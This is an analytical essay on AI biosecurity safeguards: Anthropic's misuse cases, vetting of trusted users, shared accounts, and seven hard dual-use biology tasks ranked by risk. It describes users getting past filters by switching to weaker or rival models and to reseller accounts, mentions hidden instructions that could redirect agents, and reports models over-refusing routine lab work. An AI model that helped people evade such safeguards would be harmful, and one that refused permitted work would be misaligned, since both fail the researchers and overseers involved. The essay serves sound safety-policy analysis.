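Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but its filter had stopped much less than the bans suggest. The filter did best on the chikungunya application, blocking every related request in May 2026. Staff investigated further because of the military link and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned governments and other AI developers. The platform's operator returned within days,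 and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filter blocked the subject on stronger models. Anthropic describes the help as "primarily clerical", although the tasks it lists include coming up with studies and designing them. Neither model can do expert-level biology research, so the benefit was probably small. The models' limited ability will offer less protection if Anthropic's smallest models keep improving and their safeguards stay the same.

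The orthopoxvirus application got through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. But the physician Céline Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that the researcher wanted the viruses to better evade immune defences. The confusion is understandable, since the same findings could serve either aim.

Anthropic had designed the filter to let through most work like the venom and toxin projects. It was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were professionals studying new molecules. Anthropic banned their accounts under its regional rules, so it did not have to decide whether the biology was dangerous.

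### Anthropic's argument for trusted programmes

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. A filter therefore cannot allow every beneficial request and stop every harmful one. The company infers that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It would still filter the most dangerous content for everyone else, check accounts and institutions, and keep records to detect misuse.

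The cases support the first part of this argument well, because much of the venom work would have looked the same whether the aim was a painkiller or a paralysing agent.

These cases are weaker evidence that vetting would have worked. None of these users applied to a trusted programme, and a programme with Anthropic's regional rules would have rejected them for their location, without having to judge the person or the project. If a well-known American laboratory with a government grant had proposed the same venom research, the reviewers would have had to judge the science and might well have approved it.

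Users also supplied some of the worrying context. The chikungunya application indicated that a military institute would do the work, and information shared with Claude revealed the state support for the venom project. A model that reads attached documents carefully could notice facts like these without anyone checking users' passports. The better reason to have someone else confirm such facts is that the model would miss them if users learned to leave them out.

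Anthropic also cannot make other companies follow its vetting decisions. When Claude refused requests from the chikungunya platform, the platform turned to a competitor's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

### Ordinary scientists or a weapons programme

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious on its own. A military institute's involvement is not proof either, because the US military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. These points are convincing for chikungunya and bird flu, but they do less to explain the work on toxins.

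Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, who funded the work, what the institution was connected to and whether the country had an active weapons programme. An AI company could check the first three with some effort, but the last is a question for an intelligence service. This list supports Anthropic's view that context matters, but proof of identity and a job title supply only a small part of that context.

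Gounder also quotes an anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity as saying the cases are "compatible with legitimate researchers" seeking the help that American and European scientists already get. That shows little, since the cases are also compatible with a weapons programme. But Anthropic's regional block makes secrecy much weaker evidence of one, because scientists in a blocked country have to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever they study.

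The regional block does not explain why someone would ask Claude to keep a progress report's descriptions of toxins vague. That request is more suspicious, though the researcher may have been protecting unpublished results.

Two former US officials who read Anthropic's report before its release were more alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were using AI covertly. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the scientists' chikungunya research.

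Weber wants to limit such capable models to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop biological weapons. Data from Anthropic suggest that a broad exclusion would also block civilian research. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had this potential, or whether it thought any were part of a weapons programme.

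Excluding users by country might still be worthwhile for a model that could greatly help a state programme. But it would restrict access based on where people work, which isn't evidence of what a particular scientist intends.

### A qualified insider

A programme for trusted users is most likely to approve scientists with a respectable employer, a proper laboratory and a long record. The Justice Department's investigation, formally closed in 2010, found that one such scientist, Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, planned and carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. The contaminated letters killed five people and sickened 17 others.

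No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins died in July 2008 while prosecutors were still drafting charges. Two later reviews questioned the science. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's theory that the spores in the letters originated in a flask in Ivins's laboratory. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, and the evidence did not rule out other sources.

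The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the same work three years later. Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) describes experiments that an FBI team recommended in 2007 to test whether the telltale mutations were unique to the flask. The bureau never ran them. It replied that it had complete confidence in its results and that the case did not rest on them alone. Ivins's lawyer said investigators had no evidence of Ivins preparing the anthrax, only of some unexplained overtime.

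Neither review cleared Ivins. The National Academies committee did not decide whether he was guilty, and AP's *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) notes that the auditors took no position on whether he acted alone. The case is strong evidence about vetting only if the FBI was right that Ivins was responsible.

If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, official checks failed badly. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News. A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists later reviewed his sealed medical records with a judge's permission. The panel found that disqualifying information had been "readily available" to anyone who pursued it, Good Morning America reported.

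Culp (2013), in *Lessons not learned*, uses the panel's findings to argue for much more intrusive checks on scientists who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Ivins had repeatedly authorised the Army to read those records, and the panel thought that reading them could have prevented the attacks. Culp accepts that stricter checks would wrongly cast suspicion on some scientists, but thinks this may be justified when one missed attacker could kill thousands. Culp adds that people who work on nuclear weapons are already monitored this way.

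The panel studied a man whom the FBI had already named. Picking him out beforehand would have been much harder. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A less sensitive setting would reduce that number to about 40, but the test would then miss eight of the spies.

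The National Research Council found no single test that could screen out every potential terrorist. It preferred training laboratory staff to notice warning signs, since people who plan harm usually show some. Culp reasonably objects that the council had little evidence for this approach either.

An AI developer should not read a virologist's psychiatric file, but it can watch for requests that don't fit the approved project. Such monitoring helps less against an insider who needs little from an assistant, such as Bruce Ivins, who, if guilty, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks without one.

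Vetting can also make organizations careless about other safeguards. The council cites a warning from industrial psychologists that an employer who starts testing applicants for honesty may switch off the security cameras, and theft may then rise. Verified access deliberately loosens the filter, so developers should compensate by monitoring use more closely.

### Honest researchers in a secret programme

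Vetting may not reveal that a user is working on a weapons project if the user doesn't know it either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers. According to Anthropic's report, most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The report's source is Ken Alibek, the programme's former first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992. He recalled scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

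A Biopreparat researcher who didn't know what their research was for could have answered questions about their motives honestly, and would probably have passed a lie-detector test. Their published work would have looked legitimate, and their questions to an assistant might have concerned one small step, with nothing to suggest a weapon. Anthropic suspects that some users today may be equally unaware.

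Checking the institution is more useful here than checking the individual, but it can fail in the same way. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff and accept responsibility for vetting them. It also proposes screening the sequences a model produces, monitoring how people use the model, and penalising misuse or careless oversight. This arrangement gives a university good reason to watch its staff, but a front organisation would gladly vouch for everyone.

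Developers also cannot turn to an international inspector. Chan and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification protocol. A company that wants to know what a foreign institute does has to rely on governments, whose findings may be secret or politically convenient. A developer could reasonably ask for an outside scientific review of the whole programme if a project could make a pathogen much more dangerous, but that would be excessive for help with a literature search.

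### Shared and stolen accounts

Verification at sign-up shows who opened the account, but someone else may be using it. The orthopoxvirus application came from the account of a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The application was one customer's work, and even a perfect check on the reseller would have provided no information about that customer.

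Most account sharing is probably innocent. A small laboratory might pay for one login and let four people use it, especially if approval takes months. But their projects then mix in a single history, which makes an unusual request harder to notice and trace. Developers could reduce the temptation to share by making it quick and cheap to add a colleague to an approved team.

Someone could also gain access with stolen credentials. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic describes Chinese AI companies that copied its models' abilities without permission, often using credentials stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. Anthropic had not seen such attempts against its restricted Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging, but a determined group seeking help with biology might try harder to get into one particular account than a company that needs millions of ordinary answers would.

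Bloomfield and colleagues, in their proposal for protecting sensitive pathogen data, describe several defences that would also suit an assistant:

- a physical security key, so that a stolen password isn't enough
- limits on how much one user can obtain in a given period
- software that recognises how a person types and moves the cursor
- alerts when someone's pattern of use changes

The security key is the easiest of these to justify, since it costs little and reveals nothing about the research. Alerts are harder to get right because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, nobody has good records of normal behaviour to compare against. For example, a flu researcher who switches to Ebola during an outbreak would look unusual and would need help urgently.

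Marshall and colleagues also list shared logins and faked credentials among the main obstacles to verified access. They add that some institutions can monitor their staff better than others, and that confirming someone's identity is much easier than confirming their intent. They judged that nobody had yet introduced user verification systematically for AI biosecurity.

### Evidence that vetting works

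A year without an attack by a verified user would be almost no evidence that vetting works, because such attacks are extremely rare. A low rejection rate is also hard to interpret. The US programme that clears people to handle the most dangerous pathogens had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%, by the time of the National Research Council's review. The council could not tell whether the checks were too lenient or laboratories had already screened out unsuitable candidates, because nobody knew how many applicants were dangerous.

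Independent auditors could test the vetting process by submitting false applications with believable employers and references and counting how many succeed. If none of 100 applications succeeded, the real success rate for similar applications could still be as high as about 3%. The result would also apply only to attackers no better than the auditors, so the tests would need to include people with real scientific credentials.

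Auditors would also have to test what happens after approval. With an institution's consent, they could take over a verified account or have a staff member gradually move beyond the approved project, then measure how long the developer takes to notice. NTI argues that managed access is valuable partly because it provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool, but that oversight helps only if someone spots the misuse in time to act.

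The effect on honest applicants matters just as much. Developers could publish how many legitimate researchers they reject, how long decisions take, and how both figures vary by country and type of institution. They should also report the outcomes of appeals. In the US clearance programme, applicants could appeal only to correct factual errors, yet 22 of the 58 appeals succeeded. An AI programme without appeals would leave such mistakes uncorrected.

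None of these tests would show whether knowing the user leads to better decisions about difficult requests. Researchers could find out by giving two groups of biosecurity experts the same set of projects, some genuine and some invented by specialists to conceal a harmful aim. One group would see only the text, and the other would also see verified facts about the user and the institution. If the second group made no better decisions, the only remaining reasons to vet users would be to deter misuse and to trace it. Invented projects are necessary because in real cases, such as Anthropic's five, the true purpose may never be known.

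Even on test questions, the effect of a safeguard has proved difficult to measure. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a 2026 study of biology assistants, could not confirm that access safeguards restricted risky help while leaving legitimate help alone. Its upper estimates for the burden on comparable harmless requests were 51.8% and 40.9%, too high to reassure a working scientist. The study did not measure whether the safeguards reduced real-world risk.

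Outsiders may have to wait for better evidence, because no US government policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins praised Anthropic for publishing its cases but noted that the company had acted voluntarily. In the meantime, developers can limit the damage from mistakenly approving an impostor by withholding the highest-risk information from nearly all verified users too, as Marshall and colleagues recommend.

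## The tasks that are hardest to perform safely

Withholding the highest-risk information even from verified users is a sensible precaution, but it leaves some experts without help with their core work. A vaccine designer needs to know how a virus might change next, and someone who tests DNA screening needs to know what the screening misses. Better filters and stricter identity checks only partly solve this problem, because a correct answer can be dangerous even when an honest expert asks for it.

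### Four tests of difficulty

Four questions help to explain why some tasks are harder to do safely than others:

- Is the useful output itself the hazard? A list of gaps in a country's defences is dangerous wherever it ends up, including on an honest expert's stolen laptop.
- Do the facts that would make an answer safe lie outside the conversation? The assistant may not know what the work is for or whether the laboratory is fit for it.
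- Could harmless steps add up to a harmful whole? An assistant might answer 30 small questions that it would have refused as one large request.
- Could both refusing and answering cost lives?

These tests don't matter equally. The hardest tasks are those where someone urgently needs an answer that would be dangerous no matter who received it. Verification can supply some missing facts, and monitoring can catch some harmful sequences of questions, but neither makes such an answer safe. Instructions for building a weapon are also hazardous, but a request for them is easy to handle because the assistant can refuse without any loss to honest users.

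The scale of the possible harm matters too. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that safety tests should concentrate first on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread between people can still kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues also recommend judging a model by what it can do rather than by which pathogens it discusses, because a list of pathogens can give a false sense of security.

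### Anticipating how viruses may change

Forecasts of how a virus could escape immunity help vaccine makers, who have to choose what to protect against months before people receive the vaccine. They also help surveillance teams decide which new variants deserve attention, and help companies that make antibody treatments anticipate when a product might stop working. But an attacker could use the same forecasts as a design goal.

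Chan and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models, which learn patterns from large numbers of protein sequences, to predict which variants would thrive or escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. But Pannu and colleagues gave examples of worrying AI abilities, and the only one that scientists had fully validated also concerned viruses that evade immunity. Both the defensive benefit and the danger are therefore better established for this task than for most of the others.

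Restrictions could do serious damage in the first weeks of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened if the data tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose had been in place in early 2020. Its author suspects that much of the early research would have been off limits to most scientists, including studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and avoid antibodies. The proposal's exception for significant outbreaks answers much of this objection, but in the first weeks officials may still be arguing about whether an outbreak is significant.

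Public systems handle this work unevenly. Fable's block covers much of it. OpenAI supports some of the surrounding work for trusted institutions. Its plan for using AI against biological threats, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), includes looking for anomalies in outbreak data and sorting pathogen sequences by urgency. Specialised biological models are harder to control. Chan and colleagues point out that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends largely on who has access. NTI proposes tiers of access for such tools, but many can no longer be withdrawn. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

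An assistant can still help a lot with mutations that have already appeared in nature. If an analyst asks about a mutation found in patients, the assistant can report where it is spreading, what published experiments show about vaccine protection and how strong that evidence is. An attacker gains much less from this than from a ranked list of mutations that nobody has seen yet. A vaccine designer could also ask how well a candidate protects against known variants, and the answer would assess the vaccine without listing ways to defeat it.

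This compromise works least well for people whose job is to warn of dangerous variants before they exist, because they need the forecast itself. That work probably belongs in a closed programme with a few named users and secure computers, provided that the users get access before an outbreak begins.

### Troubleshooting work with live dangerous pathogens

A failing virus culture can hold up a vaccine, a diagnostic test or the identification of an outbreak. Experienced colleagues often solve such problems quickly, but a small laboratory may not have any, and an attacker may not either. The laboratory trials suggest that recognising and correcting mistakes is among the hardest things for novices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* cites guiding laboratory experiments as an example of an ability that drives good research and could also help people recreate biological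 threats.

Whether lab advice is safe depends mostly on things the assistant can't see, such as whether the ventilation works, whether the user has the right training and whether anyone has authorised the experiment. Even correct advice could lead to an infection if the user followed it in a room without suitable containment. Users also tend to ask small questions. A single question about a faulty instrument reveals little, but the answers to a month of such questions could teach the user as much as an apprenticeship.

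Current safeguards work particularly badly on these tasks. Wintermute and colleagues found that models refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, and that this tendency grew stronger from biosafety level one to level three. They had too few tasks at level four to draw a conclusion. They also point out that their routine tasks came from published papers, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals were.

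A user whom Fable blocks may still get an expert answer from Opus 5. OpenAI does not say publicly whether its Special Access Program covers troubleshooting a dangerous virus.

The assistant can give partial help by checking the user's records for inconsistent measurements, missing controls (comparison samples that show whether a test worked) and departures from the laboratory's approved procedure. It can also explain how to tell an equipment fault from a biological one, and refer the user to the biosafety officer, the equipment supplier or a reference laboratory.

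The assistant could also suggest reproducing the problem with a harmless organism. This makes an accident less dangerous, but it does less to prevent misuse, because many laboratory skills carry over from harmless organisms to dangerous ones. Active Site relied on this similarity when it used a harmless virus in its trial to study dangerous work. Before the assistant gave advice specific to a live, dangerous pathogen, the developer would have to know that the laboratory was authorised and suitably equipped. An institution can prove this in advance, but can hardly do so during an emergency.

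### Testing synthesis screening for gaps

DNA suppliers, screening software companies and government testers all need to know which dangerous orders would pass screening. A successful test is useful because it reveals a weakness that an attacker could use, and that weakness remains dangerous until every important supplier has fixed it.

Wittmann and colleagues faced this difficulty when they found that some dangerous proteins redesigned with AI could pass the screening software that DNA suppliers used. They published the work in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team, which included Microsoft researchers, managed the disclosure.

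The team borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers often keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a fix is ready. The project began in late 2023, and the researchers worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to understand the weakness and develop fixes. They published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improved software.

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others thought the details would help attackers. The team decided to publish the main findings and restrict the sensitive data and code.

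The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the restricted part. It sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access state their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign agreements suited to the material and promise confidentiality.

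The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. An endowment pays for the storage and the reviews. *Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed a tiered system of this kind.

This is a good model for a finding that a few organisations can fix. It lets qualified scientists check the work, which total secrecy would prevent. But Microsoft helped to design the process it describes, and it does not report how many requests IBBIS has received or refused. The fixes will also become outdated. Chan and colleagues describe a later evaluation of four screening systems, in which Wittmann and colleagues found that some updated tools could detect the proteins of concern, but warned that progress in protein design would soon call for stronger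 tools.

Managed disclosure is hard to reproduce in a chat. If an assistant finds a gap and immediately explains it, it has disclosed the gap before anyone could review it. Even a verified user might then know about a gap that no supplier has seen. An assistant should therefore do this work only inside a programme that has already agreed where the results will go.

The assistant can help design a fair scoring system, calculate how many test orders a study needs, or draft a confidential notice to suppliers. It can also explain public screening standards and direct anyone who thinks they have found a gap to the company concerned or to IBBIS. AI developers can help build better detectors, as OpenAI set out to do with Fourth Eon. Producing examples that defeat a detector is harder to support, although anyone building a good detector eventually needs them.

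### Designing drugs from toxins

A small amount of a toxin has a strong effect on the body, which makes it both dangerous and interesting to drug developers. Researchers studying pain, blood pressure and nerve disorders may want to keep part of that effect and remove the rest. Other teams want to block the effect completely with an antidote.

The two examples that Wintermute and colleagues published show that a request's wording can be misleading. In the legitimate one, the user names a cobra toxin and asks for small proteins that would attach to it, much as researchers do when they develop antivenom. In the hazardous one, the user asks for ordinary help producing a protein and never mentions a toxin, but the attached file contains one.

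Software for designing drugs can also be used to design toxic molecules. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used a drug discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. These were computer predictions, so nobody knew how many would work or how easy they would be to make. Chan and colleagues rate drug screening as a moderate risk, below automated laboratory work.

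Anthropic restricts both toxicology and drug design on Fable. Grok 4.6 is more selective and helps users neutralise toxins but not redesign them. This approach is sensible for antidotes, but less useful for painkillers made from toxins, because the drug developer has to redesign the toxin and an early version may still be poisonous.

An assistant can help with much of this work without trying to make a molecule more potent. It can compare the side effects of a user's candidate drugs, interpret safety results, point out missing tests and explain what a regulator would expect. For the design itself, a developer could ask a verified company to describe the disease, the intended target in the body and the plan for showing that the drug is safe. A genuine drug programme should be able to answer these questions, though Anthropic's venom case is a reminder that a plausible medical purpose doesn't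 rule out another purpose.

### Building tests of AI models' dangerous abilities

AI companies, independent testers and government institutes need to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. To find out, they need difficult questions with reliable answers. A good answer key may be more dangerous than anything the model writes, because experts have corrected the mistakes in it.

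This is one reason developers keep their tests private. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders then have to trust the company's description of a test it uses to decide whether its own product is safe to release. Pannu and colleagues want policymakers to consider a secure system for developers to share such tests with one another and with their governments. That would let more people check the tests without making them public.

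Some tests can use a harmless substitute, which the US government calls a "peaceful proxy". For example, the model might have to plan work that requires the same skills as the dangerous task but uses a harmless organism. Proxies reduce the danger to the testers, and an assistant can help write them with little risk. But a proxy is less informative the less it resembles the dangerous task, and a model could do well on one and fail at the other.

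Evaluators cannot measure a model's ability by counting its refusals. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, on which a model's tendency to refuse was a poor guide to the functional risk of the protein sequences it generated. They also warn that models can solve some biological tests by using simple statistical patterns, without understanding the biology.

An assistant could therefore be very useful to testers without writing any dangerous questions. It could look for shortcuts in a proxy test, check the statistics, compare graders' decisions and help set the threshold for action before anyone sees the results. A small team with secure storage should continue to write the hazardous questions and answers. Developers can know these teams individually because there are so few, which makes this task easier to manage than its subject suggests.

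### Writing threat assessments

A health ministry deciding which medicines to stockpile needs to know which biological threats are most plausible and how much harm they could do. Intelligence services and defence ministries need similar assessments. But a careful comparison of possible weapons could also help someone choose one, especially if it explains which obstacles are easiest to overcome.

Almost every fact in such a report may already be public, but most of the work is finding the facts, discarding the wrong ones and organizing the rest. An assistant that does this for an attacker has provided real help. This is the clearest example of harmless steps producing a harmful result. Chan and colleagues see the same problem in software that predicts biological risk. They rate such software as a moderate-to-high risk because someone could use it in reverse to look for hazards.

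OpenAI says it wants to support threat assessment through trusted access. For government partners, it promises to define the limits of the work, restrict it to authorised users and have experts review the model's scientific output. Expert review is valuable because a mistake stated confidently could direct money to the wrong defence, but review alone does not stop a report from containing too much detail.

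Most readers of threat assessments need little technical detail. Someone planning hospital capacity needs to know how many patients might arrive, how quickly, and whether a treatment exists. The method of attack often matters little to this planning. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. If that is right, detailed attack scenarios are less useful to defenders than they seem.

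An assistant can safely compare defences, explain published criteria for ranking threats and check a user's draft for claims that go beyond the evidence. It can also suggest moving sensitive details from the main report to a restricted annex. An investigator examining a particular suspicious laboratory, however, needs technical detail and should work on a government system with colleagues who can check the conclusions.

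### Reviewing proposed gain-of-function studies

Under the July 2026 US policy, scientists, institutional panels and funding agencies have to judge whether a proposed experiment is too dangerous. They need to understand what the experiment might create and whether a safer one would answer the same question. An assistant's criticism could help them stop a bad proposal but could also help the applicant improve it.

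The rules are hard to apply. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research as a whole. About half of the 40 projects that remained paused concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. When experts disagree this much, an assistant should identify the wording that makes a case uncertain and leave the decision to the people responsible for it.

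The proposal will also lack some of the relevant facts. The policy covers a second category, international research of concern, which NIH says includes potentially threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight. An assistant can read the scientific plan closely and still know very little about how well a foreign laboratory enforces its rules.

The policy provides little guidance on the assistant's role. Nextgov reports that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. OpenAI's biodefence plan excludes "designing, planning, optimizing, conducting, or troubleshooting" dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it. Reviewing is not on that list, so a panel member can presumably ask for help with a review. But the government's definition is vague, and a thorough review can easily turn into planning.

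For instance, an applicant could submit a proposal, correct every flaw that the assistant found and submit it again. After ten rounds, the assistant would have helped to design the experiment. To avoid this, it can focus on risk: which of the policy's seven outcomes might apply, whether the evidence supports the claimed benefit, what would require the work to stop, and whether a less dangerous organism could be used instead. It should leave the question of how to make the experiment succeed to the virologists on the panel, who need to consider it because an experiment that cannot work has no benefit to weigh against its risks.

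A referral is more practical here than in most of the other tasks because institutional biosafety committees already provide a review system, which NIH wants to strengthen under its draft policy. If an assistant sends a difficult case to one of these committees and the answer takes a month, the experiment won't have started in the meantime.

### Agents that run many steps or laboratory equipment

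An agent can carry out a long project without showing the user each step, which makes both kinds of mistake more serious. Wintermute and colleagues note that a refusal at any point can cause the whole task to fail. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, only about 61% of legitimate 50-step projects will finish. If it wrongly blocks 5%, about 8% will finish. Real blocks probably cluster in certain projects, which would leave some users unaffected and make the agent useless to others.

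The opposite danger is that every step passes the safety checks but the combined result is harmful. Chan and colleagues report that planning software and tools can make an agent more capable in biology than its underlying model, and can lead it to give help that the model alone would refuse. They therefore recommend testing the complete system, not just the chatbot.

Agents can also begin to replace the practical skill that most novices lack. In three laboratory experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high controlled a liquid-handling robot that assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Another system, BioMARS, used a two-armed robot to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work. These were ordinary laboratory tasks, and neither result shows that an agent could make a dangerous pathogen. But the results make it risky to assume that a lack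 of laboratory skill will always stop an attacker who has good instructions.

Chan and colleagues place automated experiments in their highest risk tier because the possible consequences grow as the system acts more independently. They recommend giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs, isolating it from other systems, recording its actions and requiring a person's approval before any step that could affect safety. Developers also need a way to stop the agent and withdraw the model. Instructions hidden in a paper or database could also redirect an agent that reads them.

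Human approval works only if the person pays attention. Someone who has to approve 200 routine steps in an afternoon will soon approve them without checking. It would be better to review the whole plan at the start, then stop the agent for approval before it changes the organism, the purpose or the equipment. This would also interrupt legitimate users less often than judging each step separately.

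Some of the equipment belongs to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. The operator can check materials as they arrive and refuse to run the machines, which the AI developer can't do. Wintermute and colleagues expect harmful projects to need many exchanges with a model, along with results from physical experiments. Developers and laboratories would then have several chances to notice such a project, but only if someone looks at it as a whole.

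### How the tasks rank

The table ranks the seven tasks from hardest to easiest for an assistant that answers questions and analyses data but does not control laboratory equipment.

| Rank | Task | Output is itself the hazard | Key facts lie outside the conversation | Harmless steps add up | Refusing can cost lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipating how viruses may change | High | Medium | Medium | High |
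| 2 | Troubleshooting work with live dangerous pathogens | Medium | High | High | High |
| 3 | Testing synthesis screening for gaps | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Designing drugs from toxins | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Building tests of AI models' dangerous abilities | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| 6 | Writing threat assessments | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| 7 | Reviewing proposed gain-of-function studies | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

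The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured these ratings. The main factor is whether a dangerous answer is also urgently needed. A task ranks as easier if a small, known group can do it in a secure setting, or if a less detailed answer would still be useful. The gap between the top two tasks and the bottom two is fairly clear, but the order in the middle could easily change.

Chan and colleagues might well put screening tests first, because their highest tier includes abilities that defeat existing safeguards. A gap in screening could help many different attackers, whereas a forecast about one virus concerns only that virus. Screening tests rank third here because few people need to run them and managed disclosure is already a workable way to handle the results. That argument would be much weaker if suppliers were slow to fix the gaps.

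Virologists who run high-containment laboratories might rank troubleshooting first, because they do it every week and a mistake could infect a colleague. Specialists in chemical weapons could reasonably object to ranking toxins fourth, since a poison can badly harm the people exposed to it even though it doesn't spread.

Reviewing gain-of-function experiments ranks last because the assistant can give useful criticism without supplying the dangerous method, and a human panel has time to correct the assistant's mistakes. This is probably the most controversial placement, since people who think these experiments could start a pandemic may regard reviewing them as the most important task. The task would rank higher if panels began to copy the assistant's conclusions without checking them.

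The order would also change if the assistant could control laboratory equipment. Troubleshooting would then be the hardest task on the list to perform safely, because the assistant could diagnose a failed experiment, change the procedure and run it again without anyone needing the skill to carry out its advice.

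## How a safe and helpful assistant would handle a request

Experts doing even the hardest of these tasks can usually have part of the help they want without much danger, so an assistant that can only answer or refuse serves them badly. A better system would combine the filters, identity checks and outside reviewers that already exist. It would handle each request in five steps:

1. Look up the user's access level: anonymous, verified, or working on an approved project.
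2. Judge the request together with any attached files and the user's recent history.
3. Choose full help, partial help, human review or refusal.
4. Tell the user which it chose and what would change the outcome.
5. Record the decision so that someone can check it later.

The access check has to come before any filter can block the request. Otherwise, a verified virologist would be subject to the rule meant for unverified users. Most questions would pass through all five steps in a second or two and get a full answer.

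### One request from three kinds of user

Suppose a regional public-health team wants to study a mosquito-borne virus that infects people in its area every year. It plans to sequence virus from leftover patient samples, grow some of it in a university laboratory and measure whether blood from vaccinated people still neutralises it. The team asks the assistant whether the plan needs further safety review.

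The answer would give an attacker nothing useful, though a keyword filter might well block a question about growing a virus and testing it against a vaccine. The answer depends on the university, the funding and the virus. In the United States, the NIH guidelines mainly cover genetic modification, so this study may fall outside them, though the university may require a review anyway. If the team wants federal money, the July 2026 policy has the lead scientist state in writing whether the proposal meets its definitions. If the virus is on the federal list of select agents, separate, legally binding rules apply.

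Anyone should be able to get this explanation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public rules for how its models should behave, includes a similar case. A user asks whether the select agent rules cover Ebola virus, and the approved reply is simply that they do, in the strictest tier.

An anonymous user would therefore learn the rules and which facts decide the case. A verified team could also have its whole protocol checked against the rules. If the project already has an approval on file, the assistant can compare the new plan with it. For example, if the university's committee approved only the sequencing, the assistant can say definitely that the committee should see the plan to grow live virus before work starts.

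| | Anonymous user | Verified team | Approved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | Only the conversation | Also who the team is and where it works | Also the approved plan and its limits |
| Answer | The rules, and the facts that decide the case | A check of the full protocol against the rules | Yes, because growing the virus goes beyond the approval |
| Further help | How to find a biosafety officer | A list of gaps and a draft statement for reviewers | A draft amendment for the committee |
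| Record | Short-lived log | Log linked to the team | Log linked to the project |

With higher access, the team gets a better answer here, mainly because the assistant has more facts. The committee still makes the decision in all three cases.

The approval has to come from a record that the institution or the developer created. Under the Model Spec, instructions inside an attached file have no authority by default, and the assistant should treat permissions with the same caution. A letter in the chat that grants its holder unrestricted help has no more authority than anything else the user writes.

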